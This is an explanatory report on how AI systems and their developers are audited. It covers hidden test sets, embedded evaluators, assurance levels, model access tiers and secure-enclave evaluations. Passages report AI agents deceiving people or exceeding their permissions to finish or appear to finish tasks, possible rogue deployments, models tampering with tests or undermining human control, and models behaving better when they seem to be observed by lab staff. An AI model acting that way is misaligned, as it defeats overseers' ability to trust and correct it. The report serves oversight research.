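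The company can now no longer adjust a known test set until it just passes. It has to change answers across all the candidates and hope that the auditor's random selection comes out well. The paper's main theorem gives a number of changes that is enough to pass with probability 1 − δ:

(true gap − tolerance + margin) × size of the smaller group among the candidates

The true gap is now the gap among the candidates. The margin, which allows for random variation in sampling, equals √(2 ln(4/δ) / s), where s is the size of the smaller group in the real test set.

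The paper's abstract describes this as a number the company must reach. The proof shows only that that many changes are enough, and a company might need fewer. The theorem also gives no usable answer for a test the size of the insurer's. With 200 claims in each group and a 95% chance of passing, the margin is about 21 points. The company would have to bring its gap 21 points below a tolerance of 5, which is impossible. The margin falls to 5 points only with about 3,500 claims in each group.

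A direct calculation is more informative. Suppose there are 2,000 candidates, split evenly between groups with a gap of 6 points, and the auditor secretly draws 200 from each group. Suppose also that the company recognises none of the auditor's 20 control cases.

| What the company does | Answers changed | Chance of passing | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the 400 test cases and cuts their gap to 5 | 2 of 400 | 100% | 10% |
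| Test cases hidden; changes nothing | 0 of 2,000 | about 40% | 0% |
| Test cases hidden; cuts the gap to 5 | 10 of 2,000 | about 50% | 10% |
| Test cases hidden; cuts the gap to 0 | 60 of 2,000 | just over 80% | 46% |

When the test set is hidden, a company can no longer be certain of passing at low risk of detection. To be fairly sure of passing, it has to overcorrect, which raises its risk of detection from 10% to 46%. But a company that accepts even odds of passing runs no more risk than before, because detection depends on the proportion of answers it changes, and ten in 2,000 is the same proportion as two in 400. The table also shows that a 400-case test often misses a one-point excess, since a company that changes no answers passes two times in five.

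The researchers calculated the effect on three datasets, covering credit-card defaults, reoffending and hateful social media posts. They set the tolerance at half of each model's gap and assumed the company would recognise one control case in five. Hiding the test set often roughly doubled the chance of detection. In the best case, which compared racial groups in the reoffending data, 50 control cases raised the chance from 68% to 90%. In the worst case, the smaller group made up only 8% of the hateful-posts data, and the chance rose from 1.5% to 2.8%.

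The doubling depends heavily on the choice of tolerance. The tolerance is half the company's gap, so a company that knows the test set has to remove only the other half. In all seven comparisons, the figures for the hidden set correspond to removing the whole gap, which takes twice the proportion of changes. A tolerance of a quarter or three-quarters of the gap would have given a different ratio.

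The cryptography itself takes little computation. One lookup took around a millisecond in a 128-kilobyte table, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, so 400 lookups would take less than half a second. A lookup in an eight-gigabyte table took 3.6 seconds. These timings exclude preparation. For a large model, running 2,000 cases instead of 400 is likely to add more computation than the cryptography does.

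The greater drawback is that the auditor depends on the company, which has to agree on the candidates, answer all of them, prepare the table and respond to encrypted requests. Godinot and colleagues assume a regulator with the power to insist on this, so the protocol is no use to a journalist or a charity. The candidates must also resemble the company's real cases, or passing will be weak evidence of how it treats customers. The commitment stops the company from changing its answers but doesn't show that they came from the model customers use. Checking that is a job for tests that detect a swapped model.

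A stronger design would encrypt the test cases and have the company's model process them in that form, so no list of candidates would be needed. Godinot and colleagues consider this too demanding for now, because computing on encrypted data is slow and often requires changes to the model. They describe their own protocol as a proof of concept.

### Meta and the Japanese regulators

Companies study how regulators test them. On December 31, 2025, Reuters described internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, about a flood of scam advertisements in Japan the year before. Many promoted fraudulent investments or used AI-generated celebrity endorsements. Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity, which would have cost it revenue.

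Meta's Ad Library is a database of its advertisements that anyone can search by keyword. Meta's staff realised that Japanese regulators were using these searches as a simple test of how well the company dealt with scams. They identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find fraudulent ads, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the apparent scams they found. According to the documents, the aim was to make problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months, staff were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days of the effort. A prominent Japanese legislator said that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the verification rule.

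Meta then used the tactic in other markets, including the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand, according to Reuters. Staff compiled lists of keywords for each country, described in one document as "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". They also had Meta's systems recheck every ad that appeared in a new search of the library.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that removing scam ads from the library was not misleading because it also removed them from Meta's platforms, so fewer scams in the library meant fewer on the platform. He added that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year. Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called the practice "regulatory theater".

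Stone's point has some merit. Unlike the insurer in the earlier example, which lies about its decisions, Meta did delete the ads, and this helped people who would have seen them. But the regulators were judging the whole platform by a few searches, and Meta had cleaned up the results of those searches more thoroughly than the rest, so the drop in scam ads the regulators found overstated the drop across the platform. It is unclear by how much, because the documents Reuters describes do not compare the cleaned searches with a random sample of ads.

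*EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam* (ABC News, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, the European Commission made a preliminary finding that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act. The Commission said its investigation had found millions of deceptive ads. Meta "firmly" rejected the finding and said it had taken down 159 million ads in the past year. The reported findings concern how Meta assesses and handles scams, not its searches of the library.

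Comparing two sources would not have exposed what happened in Japan, because the deleted ads were gone from both the library and users' screens. Unpredictable searches would have been more likely to expose it. Regulators could draw terms at random from a long list, change them each time and save the first results before Meta's systems recheck the ads. Meta would see the searches only after the regulators had their sample. To do well on such a test, it would have to remove scams across the whole list, which is much closer to what the regulators wanted.

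## The case for auditors with access inside the company

The public learned from Meta's internal documents how the company had prepared for regulators' searches. Regulators could have searched the Ad Library for years without finding those documents, but an auditor working inside Meta could have asked to see them. Supporters of inside access want outsiders to examine confidential records, talk to staff, test unreleased models and then publish their conclusions.

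In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues argue that developers have legitimate reasons to keep much of this material secret, and that interpreting it often takes an expert. Financial auditors handle a similar problem by reading a company's books in confidence and publishing an opinion on them. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and the nonprofit lab Transluce, so they have an interest in whether auditors get this access.

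A correct test of one product can still give a false picture of the company. Developers run many versions of their models, including research versions, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor may find the public chatbot well controlled and never see a riskier version. And if a company protects its product but not its model weights, a thief could run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues call such mistakes "abstraction errors" and want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

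Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the most severe risks may arise long before then, while the company is using the model internally. A model might, for example, try to corrupt the training of its successor.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

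Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor still has to take on trust.

**Level 1, limited assurance,** takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditor questions several versions of one system, reads the reasoning the model writes before it answers, and can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. It also reads some internal documents and interviews key staff. With this access, the auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. For most other matters, such as how the company trained the model, the auditor accepts written statements, and it cannot rule out deliberate concealment.

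**Level 2 (moderate assurance)** takes months and covers the company's practices more broadly. The auditor sees some of the model's internal workings, samples of training and testing logs, and records of how the company used its computing power. It interviews staff in several departments, reruns some of the company's tests, and checks that the audited model is the one in use. This can expose carelessness and selective reporting of good results. The auditor still assumes the parts it sampled are typical and the company is not actively deceiving it.

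At **Level 3, high assurance,** auditors stay in place for years, with full access to every model and the authority to examine any system or decision. They watch major training runs and releases as they happen, and track the company's computing power, so a large undeclared training run should show up as a gap in the records. They could catch most concealment, but they still have to trust that the monitoring tools work, that nobody has tampered with the supply of chips, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

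**Level 4, very high assurance,** assumes that the company may be well funded and trying hard to cheat. Several separately chosen teams would inspect sites at short notice, take sample chips apart to look for tampering and check logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. Employees could earn bounties for reporting hidden computing. The audit could catch even fairly small secret training runs, but not an entirely new method of evasion. Brundage and colleagues think it may one day be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

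They recommend level 1 for every developer of frontier models, meaning those within about a year of the best available, and level 2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers. Level 1 was already the best current practice when they wrote in January 2026. They expected level 2 to be workable by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising their methods. They judged levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible because these need much better ways to account for computing power and detect undisclosed training. They thought that with heavy investment, level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year.

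Cost is another argument against the higher levels. The paper's very rough estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for level 3 or 4.

The levels are meant for AI developers, but the insurer's declaration shows how the first two differ. A level 1 auditor would accept the claims file, calculate a gap of 3.3 points and truthfully report that it found no gap above 5 points in the records it received. A level 2 auditor would have time to pick claims from the call-centre log and check whether they appear in the file.

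| What the insurer did | Would a level 1 auditor find out? | Would a level 2 auditor find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessly left 600 refusals out of the file | Probably not | Probably, by tracing claims from the log |
| Tested three models and reported the best result | Probably not | Probably, from the testing records |
| Replaced the tested model during the audit | Probably not | Probably, by checking the model in use |
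| Deleted the 600 refusals from the log as well | No | Probably not |
| Used an undeclared model for its most expensive claims | No | Probably not |

### What each kind of access adds

"Inside access" can mean different things. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time to examine it.

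An auditor with black-box access can learn more if the developer also supplies a "helpful-only" version of the model, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. When the ordinary model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the auditor can't easily tell whether it is capable of helping. Testing the helpful-only version makes this easier to judge.

Grey-box access lets an auditor see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An auditor who could only ask questions would need about 30,000 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it. With the probabilities, the auditor could calculate how likely that exact answer is without waiting for it to appear, though other wordings would need their own calculations. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, or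 training the model further on the auditor's own data, which can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss.

White-box access lets auditors see and change all the model's internal activity. They can then look for patterns associated with lying, or search for hidden behaviour far more directly than by trying one question after another. This access also gives them the most opportunity to copy or reconstruct the model.

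Sources use the labels differently. Brundage and colleagues list the model's raw scores for possible next words under black-box access, in their level 1, but Charnock and colleagues class those scores as grey-box. An audit report is therefore clearer if it lists what the auditor could see and do.

Companies can also share different amounts of information about a model with auditors. At the least, a company might answer yes or no to a question about its own tests. For example, OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. With the full test transcripts, an auditor could check whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because the developer had set the test up badly.

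Short deadlines can keep evaluators from making full use of their access. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week they can run existing tests, but they usually can't design new ones or repeat those that failed. During a longer evaluation, though, the developer may change the model and release a version the evaluators didn't test.

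The Code also requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not explain what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

- black-box access and minimal information, for minor updates or low-risk models
- grey-box access and substantial information, for models with significantly greater abilities
- white-box access and comprehensive information, for exceptional advances or when a release depends on the result

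They believe these correspond to the Code's references to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, but this is their own reading of the Code.

### Conditions for evaluators

Access agreements have mostly been private contracts whose terms vary by company. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, published a common standard, AEF-1, on December 4, 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, their pay must not depend on the results, and they must be free to choose their methods. They must also have "sufficient technical access" for whatever they are evaluating. As Charnock and colleagues note, AEF-1 does not specify which kind of access each evaluation needs.

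Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds larger gaps. He argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. To make a slowdown verifiable, he proposed embedding outside evaluators in the companies. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to its own risk teams' and the right to publish their findings, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge.

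Six days later, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, set out five conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026):

1. Evaluators should be independent of the company and keep full editorial control. The company should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them or reward them for particular findings.
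2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. The company may request redactions only through a time-limited process, to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
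4. Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings or reasonable choices of method. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits and confidence that their funding will continue.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. Exceptions may protect the sensitive data of customers and other third parties.

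The signatories called embedded evaluation a complement to public transparency and wider access for researchers, not a replacement for them.

### What inside access produced in 2026

METR published the most extensive of these assessments, the Frontier Risk Report, in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how their staff used those models. METR prepared a private report on each company and a public one summarising its findings across all four, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised it.

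METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concludes that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

The evidence included public reports, METR's own tests, and incidents that companies had reported privately to METR. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

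METR says its broad access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier work had needed. But it still took some things on trust. It was confident that companies could monitor agents by reading the agents' reasoning, partly because the companies said they had not deliberately trained that reasoning to look legible. A company could also have left incidents out of its private reports. The assessment therefore falls well short of levels 3 and 4, where auditors could look for such omissions themselves.

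Inside access can also produce criticism. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey, and METR found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. It judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate but still agreed with the conclusion, because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do research on its own in key fields.

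For that review, METR used non-public material from Anthropic. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, some of it came from an earlier review, including five passages missing from the public version of a report, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Most outsiders would not have had these documents, and the public still can't check everything METR saw.

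In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biosecurity, and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI widened its internal monitoring after outside testers found gaps in it.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to technical help than to an audit.

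Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine whether training rewards models for undermining human control, and whether anyone would notice if the models tried. Mowshowitz quotes the publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

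Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes tighter terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. They can also read selected internal evaluations, many transcripts from training and testing, and OpenAI's written safety arguments. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI pays for computing but not for Transluce's work.

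Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. The pilot is as short as a level 1 audit, but some of the documents belong to level 2. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

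### Leaks, familiarity and secrecy

The Frontier Model Forum objects to wider access because of the risk of leaks, and that risk grows with every person who can see a model's internals. An evaluator who works for two competitors could also carry one company's methods to the other. Even the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can help someone work out its size and design. Charnock and colleagues think a leak is unlikely and list ways to reduce the risk. Companies can keep the weights on their own servers and have evaluators read sensitive documents on site. Enclaves could restrict what either side sees. Brundage and colleagues add that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and prospective buyers. These precautions are sensible, but neither paper measures how often they fail, and a company cannot recall its weights once someone has copied them.

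People who work together for months may also become reluctant to criticise each other. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks "really become part of the company". Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none, so keeping auditors away from staff would make them less effective.

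Brundage and colleagues would require a waiting period before anyone moved between an auditor and a company it audits. Embedding several organisations also helps, since one team may report a problem that another has excused. Neither measure removes the incentive Bak-Coleman identifies for an evaluator to soften its findings in the hope of being invited back. The strength of that incentive depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. METR's criticism of Anthropic shows that an evaluator with a continuing relationship can publish unwelcome findings, but METR also endorsed the company's main conclusion, so this was not the hardest test of its independence.

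Transluce found in August that models' answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI lab, Krywko reports. The effect was small on average, but an evaluator using an employee's account might see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

Confidentiality is a harder problem. Anthropic would keep the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards expects redactions to become "a political and commercial question". Transluce's agreement with OpenAI allows Transluce to tell readers if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and its complete report goes to an independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders cannot test those models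 at all, which is a main reason for letting auditors in. Transluce would report any serious fault it found in one to the committee, but could not tell the public.

An accurate, public finding may also have little effect. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight in decisions.

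Because findings can go out of date within weeks, Brundage and colleagues would tie each one to specific conditions, such as the model version, its safety settings and how customers access it. A significant change would suspend or downgrade the finding until an auditor had reviewed it. Installing a new model in March, for example, would suspend the insurer's certificate. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as who can approve a release, once or twice a year. They would review releases and serious incidents as they occurred, and use automated monitoring for daily behaviour.

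In May, METR gave some reassurance that rogue deployments could be shut down, but it expected ones that are harder to shut down to become substantially more plausible within months, so the reassurance needed an early expiry date. An expiry condition also works only if somebody notices the change that triggers it. Brundage and colleagues want companies to warn auditors of planned changes, which means auditors would still rely partly on the company's word. They also acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new review.

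## The case for running tests in protected hardware

An auditor who works inside a developer's offices learns much that the developer would rather keep private, and the developer often learns what the auditor is testing for. Supporters of protected hardware argue that many tests require neither disclosure. The developer can send its model and the auditor can send its questions to a hardware enclave, which hides its contents even from the machine's owner. A program inside the enclave runs the test and releases only the result.

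An ordinary test can expose the insurer's model and the auditor's test claims. If the model leaked, a rival could copy it, and a dishonest claimant could try out false claims on it until one passed. An insurer that recognised the auditor's 400 test claims could pass by changing two answers. A contract can forbid copying and cheating, but neither side can easily tell whether the other has kept to it. If the test runs in an enclave, the auditor never holds the model, and the insurer's staff never see the test claims. The chip can also sign the result, so readers of the score rely less on whoever ran the test.

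### How an attestable audit works

Schnabl and colleagues designed Attestable Audits for a developer that won't share its weights, an auditor that will show its tests only to a regulator, and a computer that belongs to a company neither of them trusts. For the insurer, the audit would run as follows:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the test set.
2. An enclave starts from a published software image, and the hardware records its measurements, the hashes of the software it loads. The program inside then creates a fresh pair of keys: a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a message to the enclave, and a private key that never leaves it. The chip signs the measurements and the public key together.
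3. The insurer and the auditor each check the signature against the chip maker's public key. They also compare the measurements with those of the software they agreed to use. If either check fails, they send nothing.
4. The insurer encrypts its model, the auditor encrypts the test code and test set, and both upload their files. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
5. The program computes hashes of the files and runs the test in a sandbox, a walled-off area that keeps the insurer's and auditor's code from interfering with anything else in the enclave.
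6. The test code produces a single overall score. The chip signs a statement linking that score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test set.
7. The program publishes the score and the statement in a transparency log, then shuts the enclave down. The enclave has no permanent storage, so the uploaded files disappear.

In the second step, the chip has to sign the public key as well as the measurements. Otherwise, someone could show the insurer a genuine enclave's measurements alongside their own key, and read the model when it arrived. In the sixth step, the chip also has to sign the score. The paper's text describes this, but in its pseudocode the chip signs only the hashes, and the program publishes the score separately. An engineer who copied the pseudocode exactly would let anyone attach a false score to a genuine signature.

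After the audit, customers can check that they are dealing with the audited model. The insurer loads its model into a second enclave, where a program compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. A claimant then sends an encrypted claim and gets a decision, with a signed statement linking the claim, the decision, the model and its audit score. If the decision looks wrong, the claimant can take the statement to a regulator. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use the same method after an accident to prove in court that an audited model was controlling the car.

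One optional step weakens this link. Some enclaves are too small for a large model, so the design lets the developer quantise it first, which means storing each weight with less precision. An enclave does this and signs a statement that the quantised model came from the original. The auditor can then test the quantised model while customers use the original. But the signature doesn't show that the two behave the same way, and they may not, so an insurer close to its 5-point limit might pass with one and fail with the other.

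### Speed, scores and price

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights that anyone can download. They ran it in Amazon Web Services (AWS) enclaves, which used ordinary processors (CPUs) rather than the graphics processors (GPUs) that usually run AI models. They quantised the model to four bits per weight so that it would fit. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering multiple-choice questions, summaries and replies to possibly toxic messages. They repeated the tests outside the enclave, and again on a GPU with a 16-bit version of the model. Speed and price are measured here in tokens, the word fragments that the model reads and writes.

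| | CPU with enclave | CPU without enclave | GPU without enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave does not seem to have lowered the accuracy. The same four-bit model scored 52.6% outside the enclave on the same number of processor cores, and 48.6% on twice as many. With 500 questions, chance can easily produce differences of that size. The researchers attribute the better GPU score to more precise weights and a longer input limit. The test program also could not read the format of some of the enclave model's answers, and leaving those out raises its accuracy to 57.4%. A signed score is therefore accurate only for the exact version of the model that produced it.

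Using the enclave cost about 2.2 times as much as using the same CPU cores without it, because the researchers had to rent a larger machine. It cost about 48 times as much as using the GPU. The paper says its prototype costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that figure is for the CPU without the enclave.

The time and expense would matter little in a small audit. If each of the insurer's 400 test claims took 250 tokens, the test would take about 15 hours in a CPU enclave and cost less than $6. On the GPU it would take just over eight minutes. The slow speed would be a much greater problem in the later checks, because every customer's claim would have to go through an enclave too. A CPU enclave also cannot run the largest models.

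Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with built-in enclave support to cut the overhead to as little as fivefold. Nvidia, which makes such GPUs, reports a slowdown of less than 5%. The two pilots that have used these GPUs cite Nvidia's figure and give no measurement of their own.

### From public stand-ins to a Gemini model

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for analysing data its owners won't share, ran the first pilot in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. As Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the pilot used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, supplied by Anthropic in place of its own models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret tests. The enclave combined an AMD processor with an Nvidia H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud.

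OpenMined's software, PySyft, let each side publish a mock version of its files, with the same format but invented contents. A researcher could write the test code using the mock files, and both organisations then read and approved the code before it ran on the real ones. Even with everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and delivering the result took only 71 seconds of that, and the rest was spent writing and approving the test.

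This pilot involved no secrets, so it could not show whether a company would trust an enclave with a valuable model. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the technique needed significant efficiency improvements before it would be viable for frontier models. In March, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed an agreement with OpenMined to research tests of this kind. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) says the work will inform voluntary standards.

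The second pilot used real secrets. On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the world's first double-blind evaluations of a proprietary, frontier-class model (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit where Miles Brundage works, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of the smaller Gemini models. AVERI used prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm, taken from a reserve that the benchmark consortium MLCommons had never shown to any model. The Singapore institute wrote its own prompts to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

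The technical report *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven steps. The two sides first agree to work together. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it, and then both obtain and check the enclave's signed measurements. They can exchange mock versions if their code has to fit together closely. Next they upload their real files and code, and each reviews and approves the other's. Once both have approved, the program runs and sends the result to one or both sides, as they agreed.

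The review is difficult because a developer may want to keep the code that runs its model secret, but an auditor can't approve hidden code that might copy the test prompts and send them out. The report proposes letting the developer hide parts of its code as long as those parts use only functions from an approved list. These are basic operations from public software, such as adding two tables of numbers, and none can send data over a network. A program in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use nothing else. The auditor can then be fairly confident that the code won't leak the prompts, without learning how it works.

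This did not fully work for Gemini. The model depends on Google's private software, and replacing all of it with public equivalents was too large a job for the pilot. AVERI therefore could not inspect or automatically check all the code that would handle its prompts. The report says Google told AVERI about the problem and AVERI accepted the arrangement.

The pilot also left the scoring to AVERI's staff, who received the model's encrypted answers, decrypted them and judged them. In Attestable Audits, the program computes the score inside the enclave, so the chip's signature can cover it. Human scoring is reasonable, because judging whether an answer is harmful often takes an expert, but the signature can then cover only how the model produced its answers. Anyone who relies on the score also has to trust AVERI's judgement.

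The report shows that two organisations could agree to put a commercial model and a secret test into the same enclave and get answers out. It publishes no scores and does not assess how safe the model was. Its authors all come from the five organisations that took part, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges early funding and support from Google.

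The pilot also leaves open whether the approach works for much larger models. Flash-Lite ran on one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would need at least 13 H100s just to hold the weights. The report names protected clusters of many GPUs as the next milestone. In their account of the 2024 pilot, Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between GPUs in such clusters could reveal secrets about a model. For now, according to the 2026 report, people are a bigger bottleneck than computing because legal agreements and code reviews take so much time.

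### What both sides still have to trust

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for anyone who receives a message from an enclave. The signature must trace back to the chip maker, the measurements must match a list of values the recipient trusts, and the message must be new. To check that last point, the recipient first sends the enclave a random number, which must appear in the signed reply. Otherwise, a cheat could reuse a genuine message from an earlier, honest run.

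The first check depends on the chip maker. During manufacture, the maker puts secret numbers in each chip, and the chip derives its signing key from them. The maker also issues the certificates that identify a chip as genuine, so it could misuse its certification keys to vouch for a fake one. According to the 2026 report by Trask and colleagues, the cloud company and the chip maker would therefore have to collude to break the guarantee. But they may be the same company. In the Attestable Audits prototype, AWS both owned the machines and vouched for the enclave, so it could have broken the guarantee on its own.

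The **firmware**, the lowest layer of software on the chip, is secret too, so outsiders have to trust that the maker wrote it honestly and without serious mistakes. Trask and colleagues point out that every customer gets the same firmware, so a cloud company can't slip a special version to one victim, and that users can refuse to deal with chips whose firmware is out of date. This makes a targeted attack harder, but a mistake in the firmware would affect everyone.

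Outsiders can read the **published code** that runs above the firmware. The measurements show which code the enclave loaded, but not whether that code is safe. If the code lets an administrator log in remotely, the administrator could wait until both sides had checked the measurements and then change the program. The enclave's messages would still look genuine, so somebody has to read the code beforehand to make sure it allows no such login.

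The same example casts doubt on Trask and colleagues' speculation that an enclave could stop a highly advanced model that tampered with its own test, because the hash would no longer match. A hash taken when the software loads does not change if a person or a model alters the software later. To catch the tampering, the enclave would have to measure itself again during the test.

Finally, both sides rely on whoever **approves the measurements**. A measurement is a long number, and to check which software it identifies, someone has to build the software from its published source code and see whether the result has the same hash. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code always produces exactly the same file. A single honest person who rebuilds the software and gets a different number can then expose a substitution. If nobody can rebuild it, everyone has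 to trust the organisation that published the number.

Bicakci proposes signed records for public agencies that use a language model to help assess grant applications. A record can show that the agency used the declared model and scoring rules on a particular application and did not alter the output afterwards, but it cannot show that the score was fair.

Bicakci also covers the step before an application reaches the enclave, when software outside it removes hidden text, such as instructions in white letters telling the model to give top marks. That software could also remove something that matters, so the record includes hashes of both the original application and the cleaned version. An insurer could keep similar records for its claims. A customer who had saved a copy of the claim could then compute its hash and check whether the insurer had logged the same document.

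### When the audited company owns the cloud

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that enclaves divide control of a computation among three parties. One runs the chip, another secures it, and a third controls the data.

In the August pilot, Google owned both the model under test and the cloud in which the test ran, and it supplied the enclave's operating system. The operating system's source code is public, and outsiders have validated the process Google uses to build it. But the process uses Google's private signing keys, so nobody else can reproduce the individual builds. A Google service also verified the enclave's measurements and signed the report that AVERI relied on.

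Intel made the processor and Nvidia the GPU, so Google could not forge their signatures. But Google might have been able to cheat without forging them. Its verification service could have approved a machine that did not match its description, and AVERI would have had little chance of noticing. There is no sign that Google did this, and the technical report openly describes Google's role. But Isaac and colleagues' claim in the announcement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is true only if Google's own services worked as described.

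For a developer that honestly wants to avoid seeing the test, protected hardware guards against accidents better than a promise does. When an auditor sends prompts to a model in the usual way, they reach the developer as readable text. Even if the developer has promised not to keep them, a misconfigured system might store them where a later training run could pick them up. In the pilot, the prompts stayed encrypted outside the enclave.

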